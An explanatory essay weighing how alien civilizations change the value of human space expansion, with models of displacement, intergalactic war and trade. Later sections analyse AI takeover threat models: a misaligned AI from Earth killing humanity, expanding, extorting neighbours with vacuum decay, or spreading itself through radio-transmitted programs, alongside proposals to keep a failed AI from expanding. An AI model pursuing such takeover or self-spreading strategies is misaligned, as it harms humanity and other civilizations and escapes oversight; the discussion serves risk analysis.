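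A large gap in value between the best use of space and other uses does not by itself favor our descendants, because they could miss the best use too. Suppose the best use is worth 1 and every other use is worth 0.001. If Earth's civilization has a 1% chance of finding the best use and others have a 0.5% chance, others would create about 55% as much value on average as our descendants would. Even if the other uses were worth nothing, that figure would fall only to 50%. The comparison depends mainly on who is more likely to find the best use, so John's argument depends on his claim about steering.

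Riché answered that his hypothesis concerns the expected value of each civilization's future, not how much difference anyone can make to it. He is right that influence alone proves little, because aliens also steer their own futures, and those futures are no worse because John can't affect them. John replied that he had understood this. His point was that the human future could go many different ways and that he could help choose among them.

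MacAskill has some sympathy for the principle of mediocrity but sees a difficulty in applying it. Let V be the expected value of Earth's future, which people could raise to V+ or lower to V− if everyone worked at it. It is unclear which of the three values we should assign to aliens. Choosing V seems arbitrary, because it treats the amount of effort we happen to be making now as typical of the universe. MacAskill would instead ask how our prospects compare with those of a random civilization, and he thinks we could reasonably conclude that ours are quite a bit better or worse.

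Riché replied that the choice matters little if V, V+ and V− differ by less than 1%. He accepted that the difference could be large for people with unusual power over the outcome, such as those choosing the values of the first superintelligent AI. The objection therefore still applies to relinquishment. One person deciding where to give money may change the expected value of the future by much less than 1%, but a civilization deciding whether to build a technology at all can change it by much more. For example, it might wait to build the technology until it had doubled the expected value of its own expansion. If other civilizations had not taken the same care, their expansion would then be worth half as much as its own, even if the two had started out equal.

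Their disagreement has a limited effect on the value of preventing extinction. MacAskill estimated that even fully accepting Riché's view would lower that value by at most a factor of ten, and Riché agreed, unless the universe is more crowded than he thinks. If aliens would otherwise settle 84% of the space our descendants would, and do exactly as well with it, 16% of the value remains, which is about a sixfold reduction.

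John also asked how letting aliens have the space differs from releasing a misaligned AI into it. Riché answered that the aliens are civilizations like ours, and each still has a chance of putting good values in charge, whereas with a misaligned AI that chance has already been lost.

### Soares's estimates of alien value

Soares also values aliens above misaligned AI, but he puts them much further below our descendants than Riché does. He ranks four possible owners of the space around Earth, from best to worst: humanity with superintelligent AI that does what people would want on reflection, humanity without such AI, a randomly chosen alien species pursuing what it would want on reflection, and a misaligned AI. He suspects that value falls by a large factor at each step, and he thinks the first two steps each lose orders of magnitude. If each of those two steps were a factor of 100, a would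 be one in 10,000.

He nevertheless expects aliens to be much better than an empty universe. His essay includes rough probabilities for a future in which humanity never builds superintelligent AI, which is close to the case of relinquishment. He gives a 50% chance that evolved aliens eventually take over, a 30% chance that an AI that escaped its alien makers does, and a 20% chance that humans keep control. Combining the three, he gets odds that correspond to these probabilities:

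| How the future turns out | Probability |
|---|---|
| Strong utopia | 3% |
| Weak utopia | 15% |
| Pretty good | 21% |
| Mediocre, with conscious beings | 15% |
| Mediocre, without conscious beings | 42% |
| Weak dystopia | 3% |
| Strong dystopia | About 0% |

Soares warns that these numbers are unstable guesses and do not come from a model. He sees a 39% chance of a future that is at least pretty good. In the remaining cases, he worries mainly that the future would be empty of experience, rather than cruel.

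He prefers evolved aliens to misaligned AI because of how each acquires its goals. He thinks humans care about strangers because of an unusual mix of circumstances. Our ancestors depended on people outside their families, were not clever enough to work out which kindness would benefit them, and developed civilization before natural selection could remove the kindness that didn't. Alien species may have been through something similar. Engineers instead train an AI to do well at chosen tasks, which he thinks is much less likely to give it concerns we would recognize. He expects a misaligned AI to fill space with something simple and pointless, such as endless copies of a molecular pattern.

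Soares admits that a partial resemblance to humans could also make aliens worse. Only a creature with some interest in the feelings of others can be a sadist, so the worst outcomes, like the best, are more likely to come from conscious aliens than from a machine with no interest in minds. Humans show that evolution can produce cruelty as well as kindness. He guesses that very bad cases are rare, though he is generalizing from one species.

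### Would anyone be there to enjoy it?

Much of Soares's low estimate comes from doubt about alien consciousness. He thinks human consciousness may be an accident of our evolution that intelligence does not require. He puts the odds at two or three to one against many advanced species being conscious, but sees a one-in-four chance that his understanding of the subject contains a huge mistake. He is more doubtful about AI, and thinks there is about a 90% chance that fewer than 1% of superintelligent AIs built without regard to consciousness would be conscious.

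For someone who thinks only conscious experience has value, these odds would lower a to between a quarter and a third, before allowing for that possible mistake. This holds if conscious aliens do as well as our descendants and the only alternative is no conscious aliens at all. Soares is not sure that consciousness is the right test. He thinks people might, on reflection, be glad to share the universe with an unconscious species that had a rich history and made fascinating company.

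Others at the symposium thought consciousness would be more common. MacAskill said he was at least 80% confident that an AI takeover would lead to many conscious AIs. The researcher Fin Moorhouse pointed to octopuses, whose last common ancestor with vertebrates was a simple worm. Either consciousness evolved at least twice on Earth, or the worm was already conscious and a very basic nervous system is enough for it.

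Moorhouse was talking about AI, but his argument applies more naturally to other evolved creatures. However, he assumes that octopuses are conscious because they seem intelligent, an inference Soares warns against. Octopuses are also much closer to us than any alien would be, since they too have nerve cells and descend from the same early animals. The example gives us reason to doubt Soares's odds, but not enough to make a confident estimate of our own.

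### Could others do better than us?

The definition of a allows it to exceed 1. Soares guesses that a fair number of alien species are smarter or better coordinated than humans when they reach our level of technology. Riché observes that people who think humanity has especially worrying values should expect others to make more of the space than we would. Earth's civilization would have to be unusually bad for this effect to be large, so the possibility matters mostly to people who are already pessimistic about humanity.

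Some moral theories favor aliens for a different reason. Michael St Jules, an independent researcher who took part in the symposium, thinks we do no good by creating happy people, although we should make sure anyone who will exist has a good life. On this view, filling galaxies with our descendants has little value in itself. MacAskill pointed out that almost anything we do changes which people are born on Earth later, so it is hard to say we benefit those particular people. But distant aliens will exist whatever we do, so we can benefit them by leaving them our space.

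The benefit is smaller than it first appears, because a theory that gives no credit for creating new humans can give none for creating new aliens. Most of those who would eventually live in the spare galaxies would be new aliens, born only because the space was available. The theory would count gains to aliens who exist anyway, for instance if more resources let them live longer. It therefore supports leaving space to others, but for reasons that have little to do with how many of them the space could hold.

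### If settlement does more harm than good

People whose main moral concern is preventing suffering often see space settlement as a danger. Brian Tomasik, who writes on his website Reducing Suffering, expects it to produce astronomically more suffering than life on one planet or a few. In his view, if we are alone, humanity's choice could be between a universe almost free of suffering and one full of it, and not settling space would prevent an enormous harm.

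Other civilizations can reverse that conclusion. If they would settle the same space anyway, staying home prevents much less suffering. If they are also less compassionate than our descendants, Earth's civilization might reduce total suffering by getting there first, so someone who regrets all space settlement could still prefer that humans do it. Tomasik notes that Earth's civilization might also restrain crueler neighbors, preferably by diplomacy.

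Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz argued in 2018 that settlement by other agents would probably be worse than settlement by humans or their descendants, whether or not human settlement would be good. Anthony DiGiovanni disputed this in 2021. Buhler lists both works among the few that address the question. *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* collects arguments from each side without endorsing them. One is that humans seem unusually compassionate compared with other animals on Earth, so they may be more compassionate than other civilizations. On the other side, humans are conscious, and a civilization descended from them could contain more suffering than one in which nobody feels anything. Humans are also likely to be biased in their own favor.

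The argument from compassion should compare humans with aliens who reach space, not with other animals on Earth, which have not built civilizations. If compassion helps a species to build one, as Riché's account of cooperation suggests, those aliens will also be unusually compassionate compared with the animals on their own planets. Doubts about whether aliens are conscious lower the value of alien settlement for someone who hopes for happy lives, but make it seem safer than settlement by our descendants to someone who fears suffering.

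### What the estimates do to the value of expanding

Finnveden worked out how much these differences matter. If e is the value that Earth's civilization creates per unit of space and x is the value that others create, then expansion into a volume V changes the value of the universe by

V × (e − d × x).

When e is 1, x equals a. The displacement share reduces the benefit of reaching space but not the benefit of using it better. If Earth's civilization will expand anyway, raising e by 0.1 adds 0.1 per unit, however many other civilizations there are. For this reason, Finnveden and Riché both think that crowding favors work on the quality of the future over work on preventing extinction.

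The table gives the value that expansion adds per unit of space, using Finnveden's displacement share of 64% and Riché's 84%:

| Value Earth's civilization creates (e) | Value others create (x) | Added if d is 64% | Added if d is 84% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.42 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | 1.64 | 1.84 |
| −1 | −1 | −0.36 | −0.16 |
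| −1 | −2 | 0.28 | 0.68 |

Finnveden estimates that aliens would settle 64% of the space humans could settle if humans didn't. If aliens would use that space as well as humans would, human expansion is worth 36% of what it would be if alien settlement had no value. It is worth 68% (which he rounds to 70%) if alien settlement is half as valuable as ours, and 164% if it is as harmful as ours is good.

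For the case where both kinds of settlement are harmful, he writes that expansion from Earth would reduce total harm if alien settlement were more than 1.4 times as bad as ours. That figure is slightly too low. The break-even ratio is 1/d, where d is the displacement share, so it is 1.56 when d is 64%. His 1.4 fits a share of about 70%, the rounded figure in his essay's summary. With Riché's 84%, the ratio falls to 1.19, so alien settlement would only have to be modestly worse than ours for our expansion to reduce total harm.

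Riché multiplies his 84% by the cautious 90% and concludes that others would replace about 75% of the value that Earth's expansion was expected to create. Using 99% instead would raise this only to 83%. Soares's view changes the result far more. If a is 0.01 or less, others replace under 1% of the value of a successful expansion, and the decision is nearly the same as it would be in an empty universe. A high displacement share therefore matters only to someone who thinks aliens would do something substantially good or bad with the space.

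Multiplying an average d by an average a can also give the wrong answer, because the two may be correlated. Suppose that half of the space Earth's civilization could claim is in crowded worlds, where others would take all of it, and half is in worlds where nobody else would come. If a is 0.8 in the crowded worlds and 0.2 in the others, both averages are 0.5, and their product is 0.25. But others would replace 0.8 of the value in the crowded half and nothing in the rest, or 0.4 overall. The formula should therefore use the a of the aliens who would actually arrive. If Finnveden is right that life in crowded worlds tends to develop much as it did here, those aliens should resemble us more than a random species that evolution might produce.

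## What happens when civilizations meet, and how does one that stayed home fare?

The estimates of displaced space assume that whoever reaches a galaxy first keeps it. If later arrivals could take it by force, Earth's civilization might eventually lose what it had settled, or gain far more. Civilizations might also trade with their neighbors or copy them, and each would then affect what the others did with their space.

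### Attack and defense between galaxies

AI researcher Millidge (2025) imagines a war between the Milky Way and Andromeda, which are 2.5 million light years apart. Each galaxy belongs to a civilization that has reached the limits of known physics and can use the energy of all the galaxy's stars. He considers lasers, projectiles moving at nearly the speed of light, and invasion ships, and finds that distance weakens all of them.

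A galaxy's lasers could together focus about 10³⁵ watts on an area a few hundred kilometers across, delivering enough energy in about a thousandth of a second to blow Earth apart. The target would have no warning before the beam arrived. But light takes 2.5 million years each way, so the attackers' information about the target's position would be five million years old when the beam arrived. Stars and planets move predictably enough to be hit anyway. But a habitat that changed its speed by one kilometer per second just after the light the attackers saw had left it could be 17 light years from where they expected.

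Projectiles can steer toward a moving target, but they travel slower than light. If the projectiles travel at 90% of light speed, the defenders could have up to 280,000 years of warning. They would only have to push each projectile slightly off course, which takes much less energy than launching it. Invasion ships would have to brake, and their exhaust would be visible for thousands of years before they arrived.

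Millidge concludes that a civilization spread among moving habitats could hold its galaxy with a fraction of the resources an attacker would need, although it would suffer losses and give up the efficiency of dense settlements. Even an AI that wanted only paperclips would make more of them by staying in its own galaxy. The interviewer Rob Wiblin, discussing this analysis in 2026, expects most galaxies to stay with whoever settled them first.

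The argument assumes evenly matched opponents and leaves out sabotage, hacking and persuasion. It is weakest at the frontier, where civilizations meet, because galaxies there are newly settled. But those galaxies would be a small share of a civilization's territory. Suppose a civilization needs a million years to fortify a galaxy, and its frontier moves at half the speed of light. The unfortified layer is then half a million light years thick and makes up about 0.3% of the volume of a territory with a radius of 500 million light years.

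In a 2023 interview, *Anders Sandberg on war in space*, Sandberg agreed that defense has the advantage over very large distances, but thought war might be likely at some smaller scales, such as in orbit around one planet, where everything is within easy reach. At the largest scales, the expansion of space eventually separates regions so far that they can't even send each other messages.

### Destroying the prize

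A defender can also discourage an attack by threatening to destroy whatever it is about to lose. Suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of winning territory worth 100 units and would use up 10 units fighting the war. Its expected net gain is 40 units. If the defender can ruin 80% of the territory's value first, the expected prize falls to 10 units, and the attacker's expected net gain falls to zero.

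The threat works only if the attacker wants the territory and believes the defender would carry it out. Sandberg imagines a civilization that cares only about preventing suffering and has a neighbor whose society causes a lot of it. Such a civilization would be glad to see the neighbor's resources destroyed. Millidge expects most wars between mature civilizations to come from hatred or ideology. Even these attackers might have to worry that neighbors would see the attack and join the battle, according to Nautilus' *What Military Theory Tells Us About Future Space Warfare*.

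Vacuum decay would be the most extreme threat. In some physical theories, empty space could collapse into a state of lower energy, and the collapse would spread at about the speed of light, destroying everything it reached. Cook's Center on Long-Term Risk report suggests that a civilization might trigger this deliberately during a conflict. In one of his examples, if one in 1,000 civilizations at our stage sets off such a collapse, the resulting bubbles eventually consume about half of space. Sandberg calls vacuum decay a local problem because the expansion of space limits how far it can spread, but a bubble that started on Earth today could still fill Ord's entire affectable universe.

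### A model of all-out war

Cook's model of conflict has two possible outcomes. Either civilizations leave one another alone, or they all fight for everything within reach. The winner gets all the space it could have settled in an otherwise empty universe, and the others lose everything. A civilization's chance of winning is proportional to the space it already holds. If W is the probability of war, the space Earth's civilization can expect is

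(1 − W) × A + W × (A/S) × M.

A is the share of the affectable universe a civilization would hold in peace, M is the share it could settle if it were alone, and S is the average share of space that civilizations fill throughout the universe.

In this model, war wastes space even if the fighting destroys nothing. Many civilizations together can fill a region too large for any one of them to cover before the expansion of space puts the rest out of reach. If M is 0.5, war leaves half of a full region empty.

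To see why Cook thinks a likely war should lead total utilitarians to bet on being alone, compare a crowded universe, with 100 expanding civilizations in each region the size of the affectable universe, with a nearly empty one that has a single civilization per 1,000 regions. If M is 0.5 and civilizations like ours are a fixed fraction of the total, each universe's weight is the number of civilizations per region times the space each can expect:

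| | Crowded universe | Nearly empty universe |
|---|---|---|
| Civilizations per region | 100 | 0.001 |
| Space each holds in peace | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Weight in peace | 1 | 0.0005 |
| Weight in war, using Cook's formula | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Weight in war, if the chance of winning cannot exceed 100% | 0.5 | 0.0005 |

In peace, the crowded universe gets 2,000 times as much weight as the one with a lone civilization. Under Cook's formula for war, the two universes get the same weight, so the decision depends on which seemed more likely to begin with. But the formula gives the lone civilization a "chance of winning" of 0.5/0.0005, or 1,000, when a civilization with no rivals should have a chance of 1. With that correction, the crowded universe still gets 1,000 times as much weight, so war only halves its advantage.

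A total utilitarian should therefore still act as if the universe is crowded, unless war would destroy nearly everything. In this example, the fighting would have to destroy 99.9% of what the winner gains before the two universes mattered equally. Millidge's argument also implies that a war over the whole region is unlikely.

### A model of trade

Trade makes crowded universes more important, especially for an average utilitarian. Without trade, an average utilitarian gives the two universes in the example equal weight, because each civilization in the crowded one has a correspondingly smaller effect on average welfare.

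Cook then lets a civilization spend resources on trades that raise welfare elsewhere. A trade with a return of x does x times as much good as spending the same resources at home. The fraction of occupied space with a return above x is e^(−kx), so a smaller k means better opportunities. If k is 1, about 37% of occupied space has trades that do more good than spending at home, and 14% has trades that do at least twice as much. If k is 0.1, the figures are 90% and 82%, and the average return is 10.

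If Earth's civilization could trade everything it had at a tenfold return, crowded universes would matter ten times as much to an average utilitarian. The weight that Cook's average utilitarian puts on being alone would fall from 89% to about 45%. Trade also gives total utilitarians, who already favor crowded universes, more reason to focus on them.

Returns this high are possible if civilizations want very different things. A civilization that cares about suffering might offer an indifferent neighbor something in exchange for treating its workers well, and the neighbor might give up very little by agreeing. But an offer and its reply could take hundreds of millions of years, and it would be hard to check that a distant partner had kept its promise. Cook counts partners anywhere in the affectable universe, but acknowledges that it might be better to count only those that could receive a message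 and answer it.

In both models, influence depends on territory. A civilization that kept only the Sun would have about one in 10²² of the stars within reach, so it would have practically no chance of winning a war and very little to offer in a trade.

### What is at stake before and after contact

In *What Is At Stake?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson says we control two things. The first is what our descendants experience before they meet aliens, a period he puts at about a billion years, give or take a factor of ten. The second is our influence on the mix of cultures after many civilizations have met. He argues that the universe will be full of creatures who find life worth living whatever we do, so what matters in the long run is how far human attitudes spread among hundreds or more alien civilizations. To spread them, our descendants would have to offer something worth copying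 and persuade or force others to copy it.

His conclusion depends on the grabby aliens model, so it is less certain than he suggests. It also depends on what happens at the borders between civilizations. If cultures blend after contact, our descendants' separate history ends after roughly a billion years. If Millidge is right that borders are stable, our descendants could keep their own galaxies and way of life for as long as the stars last. In that case, what Earth's civilization does now would affect far more than the first billion years.

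A civilization that stays home gives up most of both parts. It keeps its own life on Earth but loses the lives that could have filled other galaxies. It couldn't force others to copy it, but it could still try to persuade them, since sending radio signals and ideas doesn't require territory. In *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, Hanson suggests that a world government might ban interstellar settlement to keep control of its citizens. He thinks the ban would put it at a great disadvantage if it ever met a grabby civilization, but a danger perhaps a billion years away might not dissuade it.

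### When would others reach Earth?

Hanson and colleagues estimate that Earth will remain habitable for complex life for about 1.1 billion years. If Earth's civilization stays home, others would have to cover the whole distance themselves:

| Scenario | Time until others reach Earth |
|---|---|
| Hanson's model, n = 6, half the speed of light | About 1 to 4.5 billion years (middle half of outcomes) |
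| Hanson's model, n = 12, three-quarters of the speed of light | About 0.4 to 1.8 billion years (middle half of outcomes) |
| Cook's world that best fits SIA | Median over 1.5 billion years |
| Cook's world to bet on under ADT | Median over 20 billion years |

Cook's medians are for when another civilization first becomes visible from Earth, and its ships would arrive later. In the first scenario, the chance that anyone arrives while Earth is still habitable is only slightly more than one in four. In the second, it could be around half.

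Earth's civilization might extend its time, for instance by shielding the planet from the brightening Sun, which Sandberg mentions as a way to preserve the biosphere. But it would also have to avoid collapse. Sandberg studied how long past civilizations lasted and found that their risk of collapse stayed roughly constant as they aged. If that risk is constant, a civilization has at least an even chance of lasting a billion years only if its chance of dying out each year is below about one in 1.4 billion. The newcomers might well find ruins, another species or an empty planet.

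### Would newcomers spare it?

A civilization still on its home planet would be nearly defenseless. In Millidge's account, a mature civilization's defenses all depend on being spread out and hard to find, but a planet's position can be predicted millions of years ahead.

Peter Turchin, who studies patterns in human history, observes that wars between culturally different peoples are more likely to involve atrocities. Most people are reluctant to kill other humans and must first think of their enemies as less than human. Aliens wouldn't need to, because we are a different species from them. Turchin also considers that they may have come to regard all life as sacred. In Foresight Institute's *Alien Invasion*, Hanson agrees with the writer David Brin that past contact between cultures, species and ecosystems is not encouraging.

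Human history is an imperfect guide, because the people whom colonizers killed or drove out often lived on land the colonizers wanted. At the low end of Hanson's estimates, a grabby civilization would still hold about ten trillion stars, so leaving us the Sun would barely reduce its resources. Even slight concern for us could be enough to save us, especially if we had given up expansion and posed no threat. But a civilization with no such concern would have no reason to leave us the Sun.

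Millidge and Wiblin find some reassurance in Earth's survival. Life has been visible here for hundreds of millions of years, and nobody has destroyed it, which suggests that no hostile civilization is nearby. But we could not have observed our own destruction, so the strength of this evidence depends on which anthropic rule we use. It is also weak evidence about civilizations too far away to have seen Earth yet.

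The danger that newcomers will destroy a civilization barely changes the value of staying home for someone who thinks value grows with resources, because they already considered that value negligible. The danger matters more to someone who thinks a good life on Earth is worth a large fraction of everything, but the loss depends on when the newcomers arrive. Earth has 1.1 billion habitable years left, so newcomers who destroyed its civilization after a billion years would take away only the last tenth of that time, while newcomers who arrived after 400 million years could take away nearly two-thirds.

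### Is danger from aliens a reason to build AI sooner?

The economist Wim Naudé (2023), in *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence*, argues that any advanced civilization we meet will probably be an AI, because if AI on Earth is likely to surpass humans and spread through space, the same has probably happened elsewhere. He gives two reasons to fear such a civilization. The first is that competition for the finite resources of space rewards whoever expands first. The second is the "dark forest" hypothesis, named after a novel by Liu Cixin, which holds that civilizations hide and destroy any others they discover.

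The dark forest argument starts from the fact that no civilization can be sure of another's intentions, or of how quickly the other's technology will improve. In Naudé's game, a civilization that discovers Earth can strike or do nothing. Striking has a positive payoff because it removes a possible future threat, and doing nothing has a payoff of zero, so the civilization strikes. Earth's best strategy is therefore to stay silent. Naudé concludes that we should develop AI faster so that we can detect and resist such attackers. He writes that an alien AI may eventually wipe us out if we don't have advanced AI, and that having it would give us at least a small chance of survival.

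The game gives this result because attackers lose nothing by striking and never face retaliation. Naudé notes that an attack could reveal the attacker's location, and a small penalty could make it better to ignore a civilization that never leaves home. His two reasons are also hard to reconcile, since a civilization that settles millions of galaxies can hardly hide. He also acknowledges that humans may be projecting their own motives onto AIs, which might prefer to cooperate or avoid one another.

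Even if he is right about the danger, it is too remote to justify hurrying. In Cook's world that best fits SIA, the chance that light from a grabby civilization first reaches us in the next hundred years is about one in 20 million, and its ships would arrive later still. If spending a century on safety lowered the risk of an AI catastrophe by one percentage point, that reduction would be 200,000 times as large as the chance of the light arriving. After the delay, Earth's civilization could still reach almost as much space.

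Signals from civilizations already within view that we haven't noticed could be a nearer danger. Naudé discusses the possibility of aliens broadcasting a harmful computer program or instructions for a disguised bomb. Cook cites an estimate by Matthew Barnett, admittedly not a robust one, that the search for alien signals has a 0.1% to 0.2% chance of directly causing human extinction in the next 1,000 years. That is only 0.01% to 0.02% per century. Refusing to run alien programs or build alien machines would also protect us more directly than racing to develop AI.

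Naudé's argument is stronger against giving up AI forever, because a civilization that did might have no way to protect itself when others arrived, however long it had to prepare. It might still build habitats away from Earth, and Wiblin thinks humanity could almost certainly have backups in random orbits around the solar system within 1,000 years. These would help against lasers fired from another galaxy, but not much against a hostile civilization that had settled nearby stars.

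## Would a misaligned AI from Earth destroy value that others would have created?

A misaligned AI from Earth could do to other civilizations what Naudé fears they might do to us. It could settle space that they would have reached later, overrun planets where new civilizations would have evolved, attack its neighbors, or trick distant listeners into building copies of it. These harms require different conditions and would affect regions of very different sizes.

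### Space that others would have settled

Even an AI that isn't hostile to other civilizations can take space from them by expanding. This destroys value if the others would eventually have reached some of the same galaxies, would have created more value with them than the AI does, and cannot take them back. In Finnveden's model, an AI expanding from Earth would take about 320 million galaxies from others on average. In the crowded world that best fits SIA in Cook's model, it would take only about 20 million.

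If the AI creates value m per unit of space, its expansion lowers the value of the universe by

d × a − m

for each unit it settles. With a displacement share of 64%, aliens who use space half as well as our descendants would, and an AI that creates nothing, the loss is 0.32 per unit, about a third of what successful expansion would be worth.

Other civilizations' ability to defend themselves does little to prevent this loss. If distance favors defenders, as Millidge argues, it also protects an AI that arrives first.

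### Civilizations that never arise

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares emphasize harm to civilizations that are young or do not yet exist. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they answer critics who think it is arrogant to prefer humans to AI. They say they would welcome a future full of strange minds, but that most possible minds don't want variety. They expect that an AI with no desire for variety would use up the resources in its region, killing its neighbors or preventing them from existing. They conclude that anyone who values diversity should refuse to give such an AI control.

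The displacement share already includes expanding civilizations that would have evolved inside the AI's territory, but not those that would have stayed home. Suppose 1,000 civilizations stay home for each one that expands, and expanding ones appear about once per million galaxies, as in Hanson's model. An AI that held a million galaxies would then destroy or prevent up to about 1,000 stay-at-home civilizations.

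Their home stars would make up less than one in ten trillion of the stars in that territory, so the loss would be tiny if value is measured by resources. For someone who cares about the inhabitants, though, the loss could be as many as 1,000 extinctions. A successful civilization from Earth could avoid nearly all of this harm by leaving inhabited systems alone, and it would give up almost nothing by doing so.

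### Attacks on neighbors

A misaligned AI could harm civilizations outside its own territory by attacking them, but only if the attack succeeded. Soares expects equally advanced civilizations to gain more from trade than from war. He was writing about humans with AI that shares their goals, but the reasoning also applies to a misaligned AI that seeks resources.

The most vulnerable galaxies would be those the neighbors had only just settled. If the AI and the neighbors surrounding it each held a territory with a radius of 500 million light years, as in the earlier example, the vulnerable space facing the AI would be about 0.3% of one such territory. The harm could spread much farther if the AI could trigger vacuum decay, or if it extorted resources by threatening to.

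The prospect of trade protects a civilization less while it is still on its home planet. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky points out that both sides can gain from trade even when one is better at everything, but that this does not make trade more profitable than conquest. European colonizers did not necessarily gain more from Native Americans' labor than from their land. A misaligned AI might therefore negotiate with mature civilizations but still destroy young ones.

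### Signals sent ahead of the probes

An AI might also try to spread by radio, since a signal travels faster than any probe. Alexey Turchin's *The Global Catastrophic Risks of Finding Extraterrestrial AI Message During SETI* describes how aliens might attack Earth this way. The sender attracts attention with a beacon, then transmits a program, instructions for building a simple computer that can run it, and bait, such as a promise of medical cures or military power. If anybody runs the program, it takes over and turns their planet into another transmitter.

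An AI from Earth could use the same method if a sufficiently capable program fits into a message of manageable size and at least one listener runs it. The method works best when civilizations are far apart and travel is slow, because otherwise the probes would arrive soon after the message.

Inside the AI's future territory, a signal only makes the harm happen sooner. It adds to the harm in places that the probes would reach too late or never. Light leaving Earth now can reach about 20 billion galaxies, twice as many as probes traveling at 80% of light speed could reach, and it can pass through space that neighbors already hold. The region at risk could be far larger than the AI's own territory. But the signal would harm only civilizations advanced enough to receive the program and inexperienced enough to run it, a stage that might be brief in any civilization's history.

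Alexey Turchin thinks dangerous messages probably outnumber harmless ones, because each successful attack creates a new transmitter. Hippke and Learned (2018) agree in *Interstellar communication. IX. Message decontamination is impossible* that nobody can make a complex message safe with certainty, and that sending one takes fewer resources than sending warships. But they consider the risk very small and encourage people to read any message that arrives.

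While people still control Earth's transmitters, they could try to warn potential victims. One proposal is to announce that Earth may soon create a dangerous AI, and to advise recipients not to run a program or build a machine from Earth until they have confirmed who controls it. Suggested targets include groups of Sun-like stars in the Andromeda galaxy. A warning would reach Andromeda 625,000 years before probes traveling at 80% of light speed.

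Supporters hope the broadcast would also protect humanity. An AI might gain less from a takeover if other civilizations were ready for it, and humanity could use the message to ask them to treat an AI better if it had treated its creators well.

Critics answer that sending a warning so far would take enormous energy, and that any aliens near enough to matter could learn about Earth without our help. Andromeda is also unlikely to contain anyone to warn if expanding civilizations arise only once per million galaxies. And if Earth's AI turned out well, anyone who received the warning might distrust it for no reason.

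### What a successful civilization would also take

A successful civilization from Earth would take space from others too. Suppose it would settle 100 galaxies and create one unit of value in each. Without it, others would settle 70 of those galaxies and create half a unit in each, for 35 units in total. Successful expansion therefore adds 65 units, while an AI that settles the same 100 galaxies and creates nothing removes 35. The difference between the two outcomes is 100 units, the same as in an empty universe.

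The lost 35 units cancel out because both kinds of expansion displace the same civilizations. They matter only if nothing would otherwise expand from Earth, either because people gave up the technology or because a different catastrophe killed them first.

Other harms count in both comparisons because a successful civilization could avoid them by sparing inhabited planets, not attacking its neighbors and not sending harmful programs. How much these harms add depends partly on whether our descendants would avoid them.

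### Catastrophes that leave space to others

A pandemic or nuclear war that killed everyone would be a non-expanding catastrophe, because it would leave space for other civilizations to settle. An AI that killed everyone and then settled space would be an expanding catastrophe.

Compared with successful expansion, a non-expanding catastrophe loses 1 − d × a per unit of space, and an expanding one loses 1 − m. The table assumes that the AI creates nothing:

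| Displacement share (d) | Relative alien value (a) | Loss if nothing expands | Loss if the AI expands | AI's loss relative to the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64% | 1 | 0.36 | 1 | 2.8 times |
| 64% | 0.5 | 0.68 | 1 | 1.5 times |
| 84% | 0.6 | 0.50 | 1 | 2.0 times |
| 84% | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1 | 1.01 times |
| 84% | −1 | 1.84 | 1 | 0.54 times |

For someone who expects aliens to use space well, preventing a catastrophe that spreads through space is worth two or three times as much as preventing one that doesn't. The difference nearly disappears if aliens would create as little value as Soares suspects. If aliens would fill space with suffering, an AI that created nothing would improve the universe by keeping them out.

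In *Implications of ECL*, Finnveden imagines a civilization that lowers its risk of an AI takeover by 0.1 percentage points but raises its other extinction risks by 0.1001 points. He suggests that the slightly higher total risk could be worthwhile because extinction without a takeover would leave space empty for others to use. Using the figures in the table's first row, a civilization that cared only about how space was used would accept up to 0.28 points of additional extinction risk for that 0.1-point reduction. Anyone who also cares about the people already alive should accept much less, since either catastrophe would kill them.

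### Would a misaligned AI leave Earth at all?

The usual reason to expect a misaligned AI to expand into space is that more matter and energy would help it achieve almost any goal. If many AIs outlived humanity, expansion would require only one of them to copy itself across space.

Riché nevertheless assumes only a 50% chance that a misaligned AI would expand. He points out that destroying humanity is easier than destroying it and surviving. Intellectual work, such as designing a weapon, might be enough to kill everyone, but to keep running afterward, the AI would also need machines to maintain power stations and make computer chips. He expects AI to automate intellectual work first, so there may be a period when it could kill everyone but would still need people to keep it running.

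He also thinks developers may train AIs not to value their own survival or long-term influence, although a misaligned AI might not have learned this. Finally, AIs might destroy themselves by mistake in a fight that moved too quickly for them to think. In other accounts of AI catastrophe, many systems gradually push people out of important decisions without any single AI having a plan. It is hard to say whether such systems would settle space.

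These arguments are strongest for early, relatively weak AIs. If an AI could maintain itself and had even a one-in-a-million chance of starting to expand each year, it would almost certainly start within ten million years. By then, the volume within reach would have shrunk by only about 0.2%. Whether the AI could survive without people therefore matters more than whether it would want to leave at first.

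### Riché's case for keeping a failed AI at home

In an empty universe, it makes no difference whether an AI that creates nothing of value stays on Earth or fills a billion galaxies. Riché concludes that if others would have used those galaxies well, the expanding AI is harmful on balance. He therefore proposes work to make a misaligned AI less likely to expand, in case attempts to align it fail.

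He compares this work with other ways of reducing risk in a simple model. Let S be the probability that something from Earth expands, and g the probability that it has good values if it does. Success is worth 1, expansion by a misaligned AI is worth 0, and leaving space to others is worth C, which is the same as d × a. The expected value is then

U = S × g + (1 − S) × C.

Riché sets C at 75% of g. In his optimistic scenario, humanity has a 50% chance of aligning its AI, which makes g about 0.67 and C about 0.5. In his pessimistic scenario, the chance is 1%, so g is about 0.02 and C about 0.015. The table shows the gain from moving one percentage point of probability from one outcome to another, in hundredths of the value of success:

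| Change of one percentage point | Optimistic scenario | Pessimistic scenario |
|---|---|---|
| From extinction without expansion to expansion with the usual mix of good and bad values | 0.17 | 0.005 |
| From expansion by a misaligned AI to no expansion | 0.5 | 0.015 |
| From expansion by a misaligned AI to successful expansion | 1 | 1 |

In both scenarios, stopping a misaligned AI from expanding is worth three times as much as preventing extinction. But in the pessimistic scenario, it is worth only 1.5% as much as aligning the AI, because aliens who failed at alignment as often as humanity would create little value in the space left to them. Riché's proposal is most attractive to people who think humanity is unusually bad at aligning AI, or has unusually bad values.

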